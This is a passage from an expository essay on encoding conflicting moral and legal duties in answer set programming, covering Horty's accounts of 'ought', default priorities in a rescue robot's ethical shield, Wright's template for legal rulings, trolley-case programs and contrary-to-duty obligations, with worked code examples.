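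The philosopher John Horty later noticed that van Fraassen's account amounts to default logic with each imperative written as a default. His book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) gives two definitions of "ought", which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares to credulous and skeptical reasoning. On the conflict account, something ought to be done if it is in at least one extension, as in van Fraassen's logic. On the disjunctive account, it ought to be done only if it is in every extension.

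To apply these definitions to the lifeguard, one can write her duties as defaults instead of using a choice rule:

```
in_danger(ann).
in_danger(ben).
save(ann) :- in_danger(ann), not -save(ann).
save(ben) :- in_danger(ben), not -save(ben).
-save(ben) :- save(ann).
-save(ann) :- save(ben).
enter_water :- save(X).
```

This program again has one answer set in which she saves Ann and one in which she saves Ben. Unlike the choice rule, though, the defaults respond to the facts. If Ben climbs out and the programmer deletes `in_danger(ben)`, the only remaining answer set is the one with `save(ann)`. The two accounts assign her these duties:

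| Ought she to | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| save Ann? | yes | no |
| save Ben? | yes | no |
| leave Ann, as saving Ben requires? | yes | no |
| save both? | no | no |
| save Ann or Ben? | yes | yes |
| enter the water? | yes | yes |

On the conflict account, she ought to save Ann and ought not to save Ann. No extension contains both saving Ann and not saving Ann, so the two obligations don't combine into an obligation to do both, and deontic explosion doesn't follow.

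Obligations can't always be added together, even when the acts are jointly possible. The lifeguard ought to leave Ann, since she ought to save Ben, and she ought to leave Ben, since she ought to save Ann. She can leave both, so a rule that combined all jointly possible obligations would give her a duty to save neither. Neither of Horty's definitions has this result, since she saves someone in every extension.

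### Which definition is better?

The conflict account is attractive because it lets a duty remain in force even when another competes with it. On this account, a lifeguard who saves Ben is right to think that she failed Ann. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) also defend credulous reasoning about norms as "not merely permissible but necessary", arguing that a skeptical reasoner excludes viable obligations too early.

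Doerpmund's complaint about credulous reasoning has less force here. Somebody who chooses the extension in which Nixon is a pacifist has to disbelieve the other one, but a lifeguard who chooses to save Ann can still accept that she ought to save Ben. The complaint does apply if she treats the account as advice, because "Do what you ought to do" then supports either rescue and she can cite whichever duty she prefers.

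The best-known argument for the disjunctive account comes from philosophers who reject dilemmas. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, distinguishes prima facie obligations, which other obligations may outweigh, from all-things-considered obligations, which remain after the weighing. A dilemma would be a conflict between all-things-considered obligations. Brink accepts that some conflicts between prima facie obligations are insoluble but denies that they are dilemmas, because the only all-things-considered obligation is then to satisfy one or the other. Brink can therefore keep both of the principles that cause problems for believers in dilemmas.

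In Brink's terms, the program's default rules are the lifeguard's prima facie obligations. These rules stay in the program on either account. Someone who adopts the disjunctive account can therefore still cite the rule about Ben to explain why she owes his family something, but can't say that she ought to have saved him.

Both accounts are harder to accept when more people are involved. Suppose a ferry with 1,000 passengers is sinking and the lifeboats have 999 places. If each passenger has a default in favor of their rescue, there are 1,000 extensions, each with a different passenger left behind. On the disjunctive account, the captain ought to save 999 people but has no duty to save any particular passenger, so leaving a place empty would breach only the duty to save 999. On the conflict account, the captain ought to save each of the 1,000 and is bound to breach one of these duties even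 if the evacuation goes perfectly.

The choice of definition determines whether a program can contain dilemmas. Under the conflict account, any two duties that block each other and have no ranking between them form a dilemma, while under the disjunctive account no program can contain one. Both accounts use the same program and the same answer sets, so counting the answer sets can't help to decide between them.

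The definitions also make sense only when default rules for duties produce the alternative answer sets. Applied to the cap program, the conflict account would imply that the lifeguard ought to wear the red cap and ought to wear the blue one, which is absurd because the only duty in that case is to wear a cap.

### Priorities between defaults

Most conflicts between duties aren't symmetrical, and Horty's theory handles them with priorities. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, illustrate it with a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot also pushes people off the bridge if it runs into them. It has two default rules:

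- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

In the hard case, someone is drowning and the robot has to cross the bridge to reach them, but another person is standing on it. The robot cannot both wait and rescue the drowning person.

Horty calls a set of default rules a scenario, and tests it in a way that resembles the test for answer sets. One guesses a scenario and works out which rules are binding in it. A rule is binding if its condition holds, nothing in the scenario rules out its conclusion, and it does not conflict with a higher-ranked rule whose condition also holds. If the binding rules are exactly the ones in the guess, the scenario is proper, and its conclusions generate an extension. For the robot there are four guesses:

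| Guessed scenario | Binding rules, no ranking | Binding rules, rescue ranked above waiting |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | wait, rescue | rescue |
| wait | wait | none |
| rescue | rescue | rescue |
| wait, rescue | none | none |

Without a ranking, "wait" and "rescue" are both proper scenarios, because assuming either one and applying the rules leads back to it. With the ranking, only "rescue" is proper, because in the "wait" scenario a stronger rule that applies in the same situation overrides the rule for waiting.

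In a small answer set program one can get the same effect by hand:

```
on_bridge.
drowning.
wait :- on_bridge, not rescue.
rescue :- drowning, not wait.
```

This has two answer sets. Deleting `not wait` from the last line leaves one, in which the robot carries out the rescue.

Horty's ranking is a strict partial order. No rule outranks itself, and if one rule outranks a second and the second outranks a third, then the first outranks the third. But some pairs of rules may be unranked. The lifeguard's instructions might rank saving a life above the ban on running by the pool, and this would settle what to do when she has to run to reach Ann. That ranking would not order her duties to Ann and Ben, so there would still be two extensions. Numerical weights would compare every pair of duties, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

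The order can also vary with the circumstances. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a second type of theory from Horty, in which reasons themselves determine the priorities. A programmer can then write down why one duty outranks another, which Ganascia's `better(lie,murder)` had no place for. Baum and colleagues and Dargasz design robots that use the simpler type, with a fixed order.

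### How an agent picks a duty

A robot has to act even in a case like the lifeguard's, where a philosopher can stop at two extensions. Baum and colleagues design their robot for reinforcement learning, so it learns from rewards, in this case for fast deliveries. A separate module works out the proper scenarios and acts as a shield, blocking any step that would violate the robot's duties. If there are several proper scenarios, the module picks one at random. If it picks "wait", the robot may idle or move left, right or up, but not down toward the bridge.

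Baum and colleagues correctly describe this as following the disjunctive account, since the robot fulfils all the duties in one consistent set and treats the choice of set as free. They also say they don't want to commit to the view that the situation has no right action. Their paper and Dargasz's thesis both swap Horty's definitions, putting the requirement of every extension under the conflict account.

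Choosing at random is reasonable if fulfilling either duty is acceptable, but the algorithm chooses again at every step. While the conflict lasts, the robot may set off for the drowning person and then turn back, so it might fulfill neither duty.

The robot learns its ranking from a "moral judge", who may be a person or another program. Suppose that the robot waits and someone drowns. The judge reports that it should have carried out the rescue and gives the drowning person as the reason. The robot then ranks the rule for rescues above every rule in the scenario it had picked. This conflict now has only one proper scenario, so the robot no longer needs to pick at random. If it had happened to pick the rescue the first time, the judge would not have corrected it, and the two rules would have stayed unranked until the robot picked waiting.

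Like Ganascia's preference, the judge's feedback gives no reason for ranking one option above another. "Someone was drowning" repeats a reason the robot already had for carrying out a rescue, but doesn't explain why rescues should rank above waiting. The robot infers that ranking from the fact that the judge complained.

A judge who believes in dilemmas would break the method, because such a judge might accuse the robot of violating a duty whatever it did. If the robot waits and the judge complains, it ranks rescue above waiting. If it carries out a rescue the next time and the judge complains again, it also ranks waiting above rescue. A strict partial order doesn't allow both rankings, but the published update doesn't check for this. By Horty's test, each rule now defeats the other, so neither is binding, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. With no duty left to enforce, the shield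 blocks nothing, and the robot may continue its delivery even though two lives are at stake. Baum and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the automated judge's rules never produce inconsistent obligations, and they leave inconsistent feedback from humans to future research.

Dargasz built the first working version of such an agent. Not pushing anyone into the water is a constraint on its steps, while rescuing someone is a goal, for which the agent interrupts its delivery and a separately trained neural network takes over. Dargasz reports that in initial tests the agent learned its reasons and priorities from feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also accepts that an agent which pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person is "arguably" reasoning soundly, a consequence of the ranking that many people would resist. The double effect programs were meant to rule out some such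 harms, at least where the harm is a means. Because the ranking compares kinds of duty, it stays the same even if three people are on the bridge and one is in the water. One of the topics Dargasz lists for future work is using expected outcomes to set priorities.

Other researchers try to prevent multiple extensions from arising. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) is meant to help a machine keep track of what other people expect of it. Suppose your sister said weeks ago not to help her cook, and now asks you to help with the vegetables. The calculus fixes the order in which rules apply and lets later statements defeat earlier ones, and the paper proves that when two norms conflict directly, the later one takes precedence. This is sensible when a sister has changed her mind, but it doesn't apply to the lifeguard, whose duty to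 Ann doesn't lapse because Ben got into trouble a minute later. The paper's definition of conflict doesn't cover her case either, because it requires two norms to give the same act incompatible statuses, such as obligatory and impermissible. "Save Ann" and "save Ben" are obligations to perform different acts.

The number of extensions also depends on how one defines an extension. Piazza and Sabatini use a variant in which a default applies only if it doesn't undermine a default that has already been applied. One of their examples has three defaults, each of which blocks another in a circle. As an answer set program it would look like this:

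```
p :- not q.
q :- not r.
r :- not p.
```

None of the eight possible guesses passes the reduct test, so the program has no answer set. But Piazza and Sabatini's variant has three extensions, one for each of p, q and r. If p, q and r were duties, all three would be obligatory under the conflict account, even though the program has no answer set.

Some of the newest work has yet to settle how to handle priorities between obligations. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) defines obligations by ranking possible worlds from more to less ideal, and identifies a procedure for resolving conflicts by the strength of the obligations as the most important extension still to be made. Connecting a ranking of obligations to the ranking of worlds is difficult because the first doesn't by itself determine which of two imperfect worlds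 is better.

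## Reading answer sets as rulings to choose between

Wright thinks programmers should not rank conflicting duties. Under this proposal, the solver lists every consistent way of resolving the conflict, and a court or legislature picks one. Each answer set is a possible ruling. In a 2019 talk, *Answer Set Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright described the aim as listing "all reasonable rulings".

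### Why an authority has to choose

The argument comes from Kant and concerns legal duties. Kant separated duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not, and held that a collision of duties is "not even conceivable". This looks false as a description of actual law. If one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases, a local agency can create a conflict by putting up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand that a state make the duties it enforces consistent. A state that punished drivers whatever they did at that sign would be using arbitrary force, to which nobody could consent.

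Kant also gives a reason for the programmer not to remove the conflict. People are moral equals, so nobody's private opinion about a disputed right binds anyone else. Only a legitimate public authority can settle the dispute for everyone, and different authorities may settle it differently. Suppose a self-driving car cannot brake in time to avoid five people who are illegally crossing a highway, and can avoid them only by hitting a motorcyclist. Wright expects manufacturers to make the car swerve where they must pay for deaths regardless of fault, because one death costs less than five, and to make it drive straight on where the victims' own fault bars compensation. Both laws are rightfully enforceable as long as they meet constitutional standards of justice.

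This leaves room for moral dilemmas, since Wright accepts that ethical duties might conflict in ways that can't be resolved. Suppose the law required lifeguards to start with the nearest swimmer, and Ann was nearest. The law would determine what a court may punish the lifeguard for, but someone who believes in dilemmas could still hold that the lifeguard failed Ben.

### Four encodings of the same conflict

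The main example is a case from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One law says to punish killers, another says not to punish minors, and a minor has killed someone. Let `k` mean that she is a killer, `m` that she is a minor, `p` that she should be punished and `-p` that she should not. Wright tries four ways of writing this down. The first gives each law an exception for the people the other law covers:

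```
k. m.
p :- k, not m.
-p :- m, not k.
```

Any answer set must contain the facts `k` and `m`, so the reduct deletes both rules. The only answer set is {k, m}, which contains no verdict.

In the second encoding, each law gives way to the opposite verdict:

```
k. m.
p :- k, not -p.
-p :- m, not p.
```

If the guess is {k, m, p}, the reduct deletes the rule for `-p` and reduces the other to `p :- k`, which yields {k, m, p} again. The guess {k, m, -p} works the same way, so there are two answer sets, one for each verdict.

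The third encoding adds a label for each law, `q1` or `q2`, to say that it does not apply to the case:

```
k. m.
p :- k, not q1.
-p :- m, not q2.
```

No rule can produce `q1` or `q2`, so neither can be in an answer set. The reduct therefore keeps both rules and derives `p` and `-p`. These contradict each other, so the program has no answer set.

The fourth encoding supplies the missing rules. The fact `a` records that an action has taken place:

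```
k. m. a.
p :- k, not q1.
-p :- m, not q2.
q1 :- a, not p.
q2 :- a, not -p.
```

The rules for `p` and `q1` form a pair in which exactly one of the two holds, and so do the rules for `-p` and `q2`. A guess that contains both members of a pair, or neither, fails the reduct test. That leaves four guesses:

| Guess, besides k, m and a | Rules left in the reduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p, q2 | `p :- k.` `q2 :- a.` | answer set: punish her |
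| -p, q1 | `q1 :- a.` `-p :- m.` | answer set: do not punish her |
| q1, q2 | `q1 :- a.` `q2 :- a.` | answer set: no verdict |
| p, -p | `p :- k.` `-p :- m.` | contradiction |

The same two laws have now produced one, two, zero and three answer sets in four programs, so the count depends on the encoding as well as on the norms. The first program does express different norms from the other three. Alchourrón's court could resolve the case by limiting the law on killers to adults, or by limiting the law on minors to those who have not killed. The first program does both, so neither law applies to a minor who has killed. But "punish killers" and "do not punish minors" don't specify which exceptions to write, so counting answer sets isn't enough to find out how many rulings the law leaves open.

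The letter `p` also does not distinguish between having no duty to punish and being forbidden to punish. If `p` means "she should be punished", its strong negation means only that the court has no duty to punish her, which leaves it free to do so, but the law on minors forbids punishing her. Wright's full template avoids this problem by using separate terms for obligation and permission.

### The template for legal rules

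The template is a more general version of the fourth encoding. Here it is for a killing in self-defense, with `forbidden` and `permitted` in place of Wright's notation, and with the legal elements of murder and self-defense shortened to facts:

```
act. murder. self_defense.
forbidden :- murder, not qual(r1).
qual(r1) :- act, not forbidden.
permitted :- self_defense, not qual(r2).
qual(r2) :- act, not permitted.
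:- forbidden, permitted.
ruling :- forbidden.
ruling :- permitted.
:- not ruling.
```

The statement `qual(r1)` means that the rule against murder is qualified, so that it gives way in this case, and `qual(r2)` means the same for the rule on self-defense. The last constraint requires a verdict, and so removes the answer set in which both rules give way. In the thesis, Wright achieved this with the rule `problem :- not ruling, not problem`, which works like `p :- not p` whenever there is no ruling. The plain constraint comes from a 2023 paper in which Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, simplified the template. Two answer sets remain:

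| Rule that gives way | Verdict on the shooting |
|---|---|
| self-defense, `qual(r2)` | forbidden |
| murder, `qual(r1)` | permitted |

Courts have long accepted self-defense as a justification for killing. To record that decision, the programmer rewrites the rule against murder and adds an exception:

```
forbidden :- murder, not qual(r1), not qual(r21).
qual(r21) :- self_defense.
```

Now `qual(r21)` follows from the facts, so the reduct always deletes the rule against murder. Only one answer set is left, in which the shooting is permitted. It contains `qual(r21)`, which identifies the court's exception, and the general label `qual(r1)`, which stays in the program so that later cases can add further exceptions. The program must still require a ruling, because otherwise the rule on self-defense could also be set aside, producing a second answer set with no verdict.

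Wright then changes the facts. The shooter did not retreat, so self-defense fails, but he or she was terrified enough to count as legally insane. A new rule permits killing by reason of insanity, and the program again has two answer sets until a court adds a second exception. Lawyers usually treat insanity as an excuse rather than a permission, meaning that the killer did something wrong but isn't to blame for it. Wright's program derives a permission in both cases, so only the label of the exception distinguishes the excuse from the permission.

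A conflict can also have more than two possible rulings. Wright argues that Kant's essay on lying, usually read as about the murderer at the door, is about lying in official proceedings. Suppose a witness could protect somebody by lying under oath, and there are three candidate rules: witnesses must tell the truth, they may lie to prevent harm, and they must lie to prevent harm. Each rule may stand or give way, so there are eight combinations. Four are inconsistent. For example, the rule permitting the lie cannot give way while the rule requiring it stands, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Another combination, in which all three rules give way, is excluded because a ruling is required. This leaves three answer sets. Telling the truth is obligatory in one, lying is obligatory in another, and lying is merely permitted in the third.

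Under this approach, which Wright calls credulous, the authority has to select exactly one answer set and accept everything in it. This differs from brave reasoning, which would report both that the minor should be punished and that she should not. If punishment means prison, she should go to prison only if the authority selects the answer set with `p`. Cautious reasoning would leave the case undecided, which Wright considers unacceptable because the state will either punish her or not.

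### Rulings, vague words and official discretion

Other legal programs also leave the final decision to a person, but their answer sets can represent rival applications of a vague term instead of conflicting duties. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code, under which snatching a bag may be robbery or the lesser crime of theft by snatching, depending on how closely the bag adhered to the victim's body. Adherence has no objective measure, so a choice rule produces one answer set for each level of it, and a judge can review the resulting decisions. If a photograph shows a gap between the bag and the victim's waist, the programmer adds a constraint that rules out some of the levels.

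*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) models admissions to state-funded schools in Madrid. When too many children apply to a school, regulation fixes most of the points that decide who gets in, but the school may award a few for other circumstances. The program checks the regulated part and gives the school its lawful options to choose from. A school may, for instance, favor the children of former pupils, but not children of a particular religion. Judges may check that the chosen option was lawful but may not ask why the school preferred it to another lawful one.

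The school's options are permissible in the same sense as the lifeguard's two caps. They all remain lawful after the school chooses, and another school may choose differently. A court that rules on self-defense, by contrast, changes the law, so the next similar shooting has only one answer set.

### Does the trolley driver's program show a dilemma?

Wright applies the template to two trolley cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five people or turn and kill one. The second is the footbridge case, which the thesis calls Fat Man. Wright argues that the driver has a legal duty to drive safely, so staying on course would count as killing the five, while the person on the footbridge has no legal duty to rescue them. So only the driver faces a conflict between legal duties.

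The programs contain the rule against murder and a rule for the defense of necessity, which permits a harmful act that prevents a greater evil. Courts have traditionally refused this defense in homicide cases, but the law isn't uniform. Wisconsin, for example, reduces murder to manslaughter if the defense succeeds. In shortened form, the driver's program is:

```
act(turn).
act(stay) :- prior_duty.
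kill(turn). kill(stay).
murder(A) :- kill(A).
necessity(turn) :- act(turn), murder(stay).
forbidden(A) :- murder(A), not qual(r1(A)).
qual(r1(A)) :- act(A), not forbidden(A).
permitted(A) :- necessity(A), not qual(r2(A)).
qual(r2(A)) :- act(A), not permitted(A).
:- forbidden(A), permitted(A).
ruling :- forbidden(A).
ruling :- permitted(A).
:- not ruling.
```

For Fat Man, one replaces `turn` with `push` and deletes `kill(stay)`. Letting the five die is then not murder, so there is no defense of necessity, and the only answer set forbids pushing the man. The driver's program has three:

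| Answer set | Staying on course | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | forbidden | permitted |
| 3 | forbidden | no verdict |

Staying on course is forbidden in all three answer sets, which differ only in how they treat turning. The rule against murder prevails in the first, necessity in the second, and neither in the third. The three sets therefore reflect the unsettled defense of necessity, whereas Wright presents them as "reflecting the presence of a dilemma".

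Two small changes confirm this. If the programmer makes the rule against murder strict by deleting `not qual(r1(A))`, necessity always has to give way. The program then has only one answer set, which forbids both acts, although the driver's situation is the same. If the programmer instead keeps the original rule and deletes `kill(turn)` because the side track is empty, the driver no longer has a dilemma, since turning harms nobody. The program still has two answer sets, because the rule for necessity can either permit turning or give way.

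Answer set 1 comes closest to describing a dilemma because it forbids both killings although one of them must occur. For the same reason, it can't be an acceptable ruling by Wright's own standard. A court that enforced it would punish the driver for either choice, which is the arbitrary force that the demand for consistency is meant to prevent. The program allows this answer set because the constraint on conflicts excludes only cases where a single act is both forbidden and permitted, and the program has no line stating that the driver has to do one of the two things.

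Answer set 3 should have been excluded too, because it contains no ruling on turning. It remains because the template requires only one ruling in the whole case, and the verdict on staying counts as one.

The listed facts also omit a prior duty, though Wright argues at length that the driver has one. Without it, the program can't treat staying on course as an act, so it can't override the rule against murder for staying. Adding `prior_duty` produces five answer sets, but none permits staying, because the programmer entered the elements of necessity only for turning.

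A program that treats the two options alike can be much shorter:

```
option(turn). option(stay).
forbidden(A) :- option(A), not permitted(A).
permitted(A) :- option(A), not forbidden(A).
:- forbidden(turn), forbidden(stay).
```

This program also has three answer sets, but they are the three rulings a legislature could make: the driver must turn, must stay on course, or may do either. Wright accepts the third as possible if a public authority explicitly grants drivers that discretion.

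### What the programmer still decides

The template is meant to expose conflicts instead of resolving them by "programmer fiat". For this reason, Wright rejects even the common principle that a more specific rule defeats a more general one. Suppose killers should be punished, all soldiers are killers, and soldiers should not be punished. The principle would automatically exempt every soldier from punishment, including those who committed war crimes. Wright also criticizes Ganascia's Aristotelian and Kantian programs because their answer sets merely reflect choices Ganascia made while writing the programs.

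The template is an improvement in this respect, because each answer set shows which rule was overridden. But the driver's program still depends on the fact `kill(stay)`, which classifies letting the trolley run on as killing, and no label records that decision. Adding the corresponding fact to Fat Man gives that program three answer sets too. Much of the disagreement about these cases is over whether letting people die counts as killing them, and here the programmer settles that question by writing a fact into the program. Wright made a similar objection to Pereira and Saptawijaya's bystander program.

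In the 2023 paper, Wright defines murder more carefully, so that it requires an act. Under that definition, and still without a prior duty, staying on course would not be murder. The driver's program would then have one answer set, which forbids turning, just as Fat Man forbids pushing.

The programmer also decides which rules can be overridden. Wright suggests that Kant would have made the duty of truthful testimony strict. In the witness's case, that would leave only the ruling that telling the truth is obligatory, and a court reviewing the output would never see the other two rulings.

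A machine may also have to act before any court has ruled, and Wright's answers to this problem vary. According to the thesis, nobody has the right to decide such a case alone unless the law grants that discretion. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019), a conference paper with much the same argument, allows the agent, in strictly legal terms, to resolve the conflict however it wishes. In a 2022 chapter, Wright holds that when the law is unclear, it is rational to fall back on violating as few rights as possible, which means turning the trolley. This fallback lets a car act, but its programmers then choose the ruling, at least until an authority replaces their choice.

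### Revising the law instead of adding exceptions

Wright also doubts that default rules are the best tool for this, and suggests that logics of belief revision may be better. The best known is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It describes how to add a statement to a body of statements, remove one, or revise the whole so that it stays consistent. If a court spares the minor, a revised code could say "punish killers who are adults", which would remove the conflict from the text. With default rules, the two original laws might stay in the program indefinitely, and only a priority stored elsewhere would keep them from conflicting.

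The two approaches are formally equivalent if one adds another of Alchourrón's operators to AGM, so the objection is about how clearly each shows the law and its development. For instance, the decisive step in the self-defense example was an edit to the rule against murder. The new program contains the exception but doesn't record that it was once disputed or who had the authority to add it.

Belief revision would make such changes explicit, but a court would still have to decide between them. Limiting the law on killers to adults would restore consistency, and so would limiting the law on minors to those who have not killed.

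## When there is no answer set or no permitted action

A court can choose between rulings only if the solver finds some. When duties conflict, a program can also fail to give any guidance, because it has no answer set, has one that contains no decision, or has one that forbids every option.

### Three ways to get no guidance

The most direct way to write down the lifeguard's duties is as hard constraints:

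```
{save(ann); save(ben)}.
:- not save(ann).
:- not save(ben).
:- save(ann), save(ben).
```

The choice rule alone has four answer sets. The duty to Ann rules out the two in which the lifeguard doesn't save Ann, the duty to Ben rules out the one in which the lifeguard saves only Ann, and the physical limit rules out the one in which the lifeguard saves both. No answer set remains, so the solver prints `UNSATISFIABLE`.

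A more cautious programmer might give each duty an exception for when the other swimmer needs help:

```
in_danger(ann). in_danger(ben).
save(ann) :- in_danger(ann), not in_danger(ben).
save(ben) :- in_danger(ben), not in_danger(ann).
```

Both exceptions apply, so neither rule does. There is one answer set, and it contains only the two facts.

It is also possible to label the options instead of choosing between them. Here `option(ann)` stands for saving Ann, and an option is forbidden if it leaves someone whom the lifeguard has a duty to save:

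```
duty(ann). duty(ben).
option(ann). option(ben). option(nobody).
forbidden(X) :- option(X), duty(Y), X != Y.
```

The results are:

| How the program treats the duties | Answer sets | Output about the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| as hard constraints | 0 | `UNSATISFIABLE` |
| as rules with mutual exceptions | 1 | none |
| as grounds for forbidding options | 1 | `forbidden(ann)` `forbidden(ben)` `forbidden(nobody)` |

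Only the program with the `forbidden` labels describes a dilemma. It uses the definition on which an act is impermissible whenever it violates a duty that nothing overrides, and its output resembles the medical case, where some theories forbid all three treatments. The label is still crude, because it applies equally to standing by, which breaches both duties, and to each rescue, which breaches only one. The program with mutual exceptions would have the same answer set if the programmer deleted both duties, so a reader can't tell from its output whether duties conflict or there are none.

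*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) describes software that makes part of this distinction when it checks programs written by language models. The software marks a program `EMPTY` if there is an answer set without a decision, and `UNSAT` if there is no answer set. An `EMPTY` program usually lacks a choice rule, which is easy to add. An `UNSAT` program is harder to fix because the solver doesn't report the cause.

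### Obligations as hard constraints

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, propose writing all norms as hard constraints. Their starting point is an old puzzle about whether norms can have a logic at all, since "pay your debts" is neither true nor false. They answer that a norm restricts which possible worlds are acceptable. An answer set describes a possible world, and a hard constraint restricts answer sets, so the translation is short:

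| Norm | Constraint |
|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` |
| p is permitted | `:- -p.` |

A constraint can only check an answer set, not add to it, so the program never derives that people do something from the fact that they ought to do it.

The line for permission deletes every answer set in which p is definitely false. Oddly, if the lifeguard may wear the red cap and the program contains the fact that she isn't wearing it, there is no answer set, as if not using a permission violated a norm.

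Under this translation, the lifeguard's duties become the unsatisfiable program above. To avoid that result, Gupta and colleagues let a norm lapse under a stated condition. If c is the condition that cancels the obligation to do p, they write:

```
c :- not p, not c.
```

This is an odd loop, like `p :- not p`. If other rules support `c`, taking the reduct deletes the rule and the obligation has no effect. If nothing else supports `c`, `p` must be true to avoid the loop, so the rule works like the constraint `:- not p`.

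They apply this to Sartre's student by letting each duty cancel the other. With a choice rule added, and with the `:-` that is missing from their printed version of the last line, the program is:

```
{join; stay}.
stay :- not join, not stay.
join :- not stay, not join.
:- stay, join.
```

The program has two answer sets, {join} and {stay}, which Gupta and colleagues present as resolving the dilemma. But the rules for the two duties have the same body, so both exclude the case in which the student neither joins nor stays, and removing either one would not change the result. The two duties have become a single duty to do one or the other, as in Brink's view. Apart from the names, the answer sets are the same as those of the program for the caps, and they don't show that the student has left a duty unfulfilled.

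### Duties that arise from a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once someone has violated another obligation. In the best-known example, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, Jones ought to go and help his neighbors. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go. Standard deontic logic yields a contradiction in three steps:

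1. Jones ought to go, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. So he ought to tell them.
2. He doesn't go, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. So he ought not to tell them.
3. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so these two obligations can't both hold.

Yet the story is perfectly ordinary, and nobody would have trouble advising Jones. Gupta and colleagues encode the norms as follows, again with a choice rule in place of their own system's way of leaving statements open:

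```
{go; -go; tell; -tell}.
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
```

The program has two answer sets. Jones goes and tells them in one, and does neither in the other. If the programmer adds the fact `-go`, only the second remains, so the program gives the right advice without contradiction.

The duty to go causes the problem because the condition that violates it, `-go`, also cancels it. The rule therefore deletes only answer sets that leave open whether Jones goes. If he had a duty to stay away, the same method would give `go :- not -go, not go`, which deletes the same answer sets. The program therefore has the same output whether Jones ought to go or ought not to.

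The same thing happens in an example where killing is forbidden but anyone who kills ought to do so gently. The program has two answer sets, one with a gentle killing and one with no killing, and no label marks either as worse.

The method works better when the canceling condition is an independent excuse. In Gupta and colleagues' longest example, Jones borrows Smith's car and has to return it before noon. In shortened form, with `late` for a late return:

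```
late :- borrowed, not back_by_noon, not late.
late :- borrowed, sick.
```

If Jones falls ill in the morning and returns the car at two in the afternoon, the program has an answer set containing `late`, but if he is late for no reason, it has none. The duty remains binding here, but only because the program can't represent someone who breaks it without an excuse.

Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating contrary-to-duty obligations as exceptions. In their example, a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is better than one of another color, but it still violates the first rule, whereas an exception would permit it.

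Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, avoid losing the original obligation by keeping facts and norms apart. They write `h(P)` if P holds, `ob(P)` if it is obligatory, and `fb(P)` if it is forbidden. Their version of the fence example adds a norm that a cottage by the sea must have a fence:

```
fb(fence).
ob(white) :- h(fence), fb(fence).
ob(fence) :- h(sea).
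h(sea).
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

The last line rules out an answer set in which something is both obligatory and forbidden, unless the answer set also settles whether it is the case. The result depends on what the owner does:

| Added fact | Norms in the answer set | Violated norm |
|---|---|---|
| none | no answer set | – |
| `h(fence)` | `fb(fence)`, `ob(fence)`, `ob(white)` | the ban on fences |
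| `-h(fence)` | `fb(fence)`, `ob(fence)` | the duty to have one |

Cabalar and colleagues call the case with no added fact a dilemma, because the owner has contradictory instructions and hasn't yet violated either. Adding the fact that the owner has built a fence restores consistency to the program, which still records that the ban was violated.

To apply this to the lifeguard, one has to add that a duty to save one swimmer forbids saving the other:

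```
ob(save_ann). ob(save_ben).
fb(save_ann) :- ob(save_ben).
fb(save_ben) :- ob(save_ann).
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

This has no answer set until she acts. If she saves Ann, the programmer can add `h(save_ann)` and `-h(save_ben)`, and the answer set then contains an obligation to save Ben next to the fact that she didn't. That is what a believer in dilemmas would want on record, but it comes too late to help her choose. The programmer can make both outcomes visible in advance by adding a choice between them:

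```
1 {h(save_ann); h(save_ben)} 1.
-h(P) :- ob(P), not h(P).
```

The program now has two answer sets, and she breaches a different duty in each. The conflict is the same as before, so whether the program has any answer set depends on whether it includes her possible acts.

*deolingo*, by Cabalar and Moar, describes software that adds these norms to a standard solver. The software labels an obligation to do `p` as violated when the program derives `-p`, and as unfulfilled when the program merely can't derive `p`. While the lifeguard is still in the water, her duty to Ben may be unfulfilled without being violated.

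### Is a missing answer set a sign of a dilemma?

A dilemma can leave a program without an answer set, but so can many other things. Suppose only Ann is in trouble, and the programmer misspells her name:

```
{save(ann)}.
:- not save(anne).
```

No rule can produce `save(anne)`, so there is no answer set. An odd loop also rules out every answer set, even if it is about something irrelevant. For example, adding `radio_on :- not radio_on` to the cap program leaves the lifeguard with no permissible cap. *On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets* (Amendola, Dodaro and colleagues, 2017) points out that such loops make it impossible to draw any conclusion, even when nobody intended that.

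A single duty that the agent can't fulfill can leave a program with no answer set, even if it conflicts with no other duty. Gupta and colleagues discuss a debtor who ought to repay $10 tonight but has gambled everything away. Their program cancels the duty when the debtor is broke. Without this exception, the program would have no answer set.

Nor does every dilemma have this effect, since the lifeguard's duties written as default rules have two answer sets.

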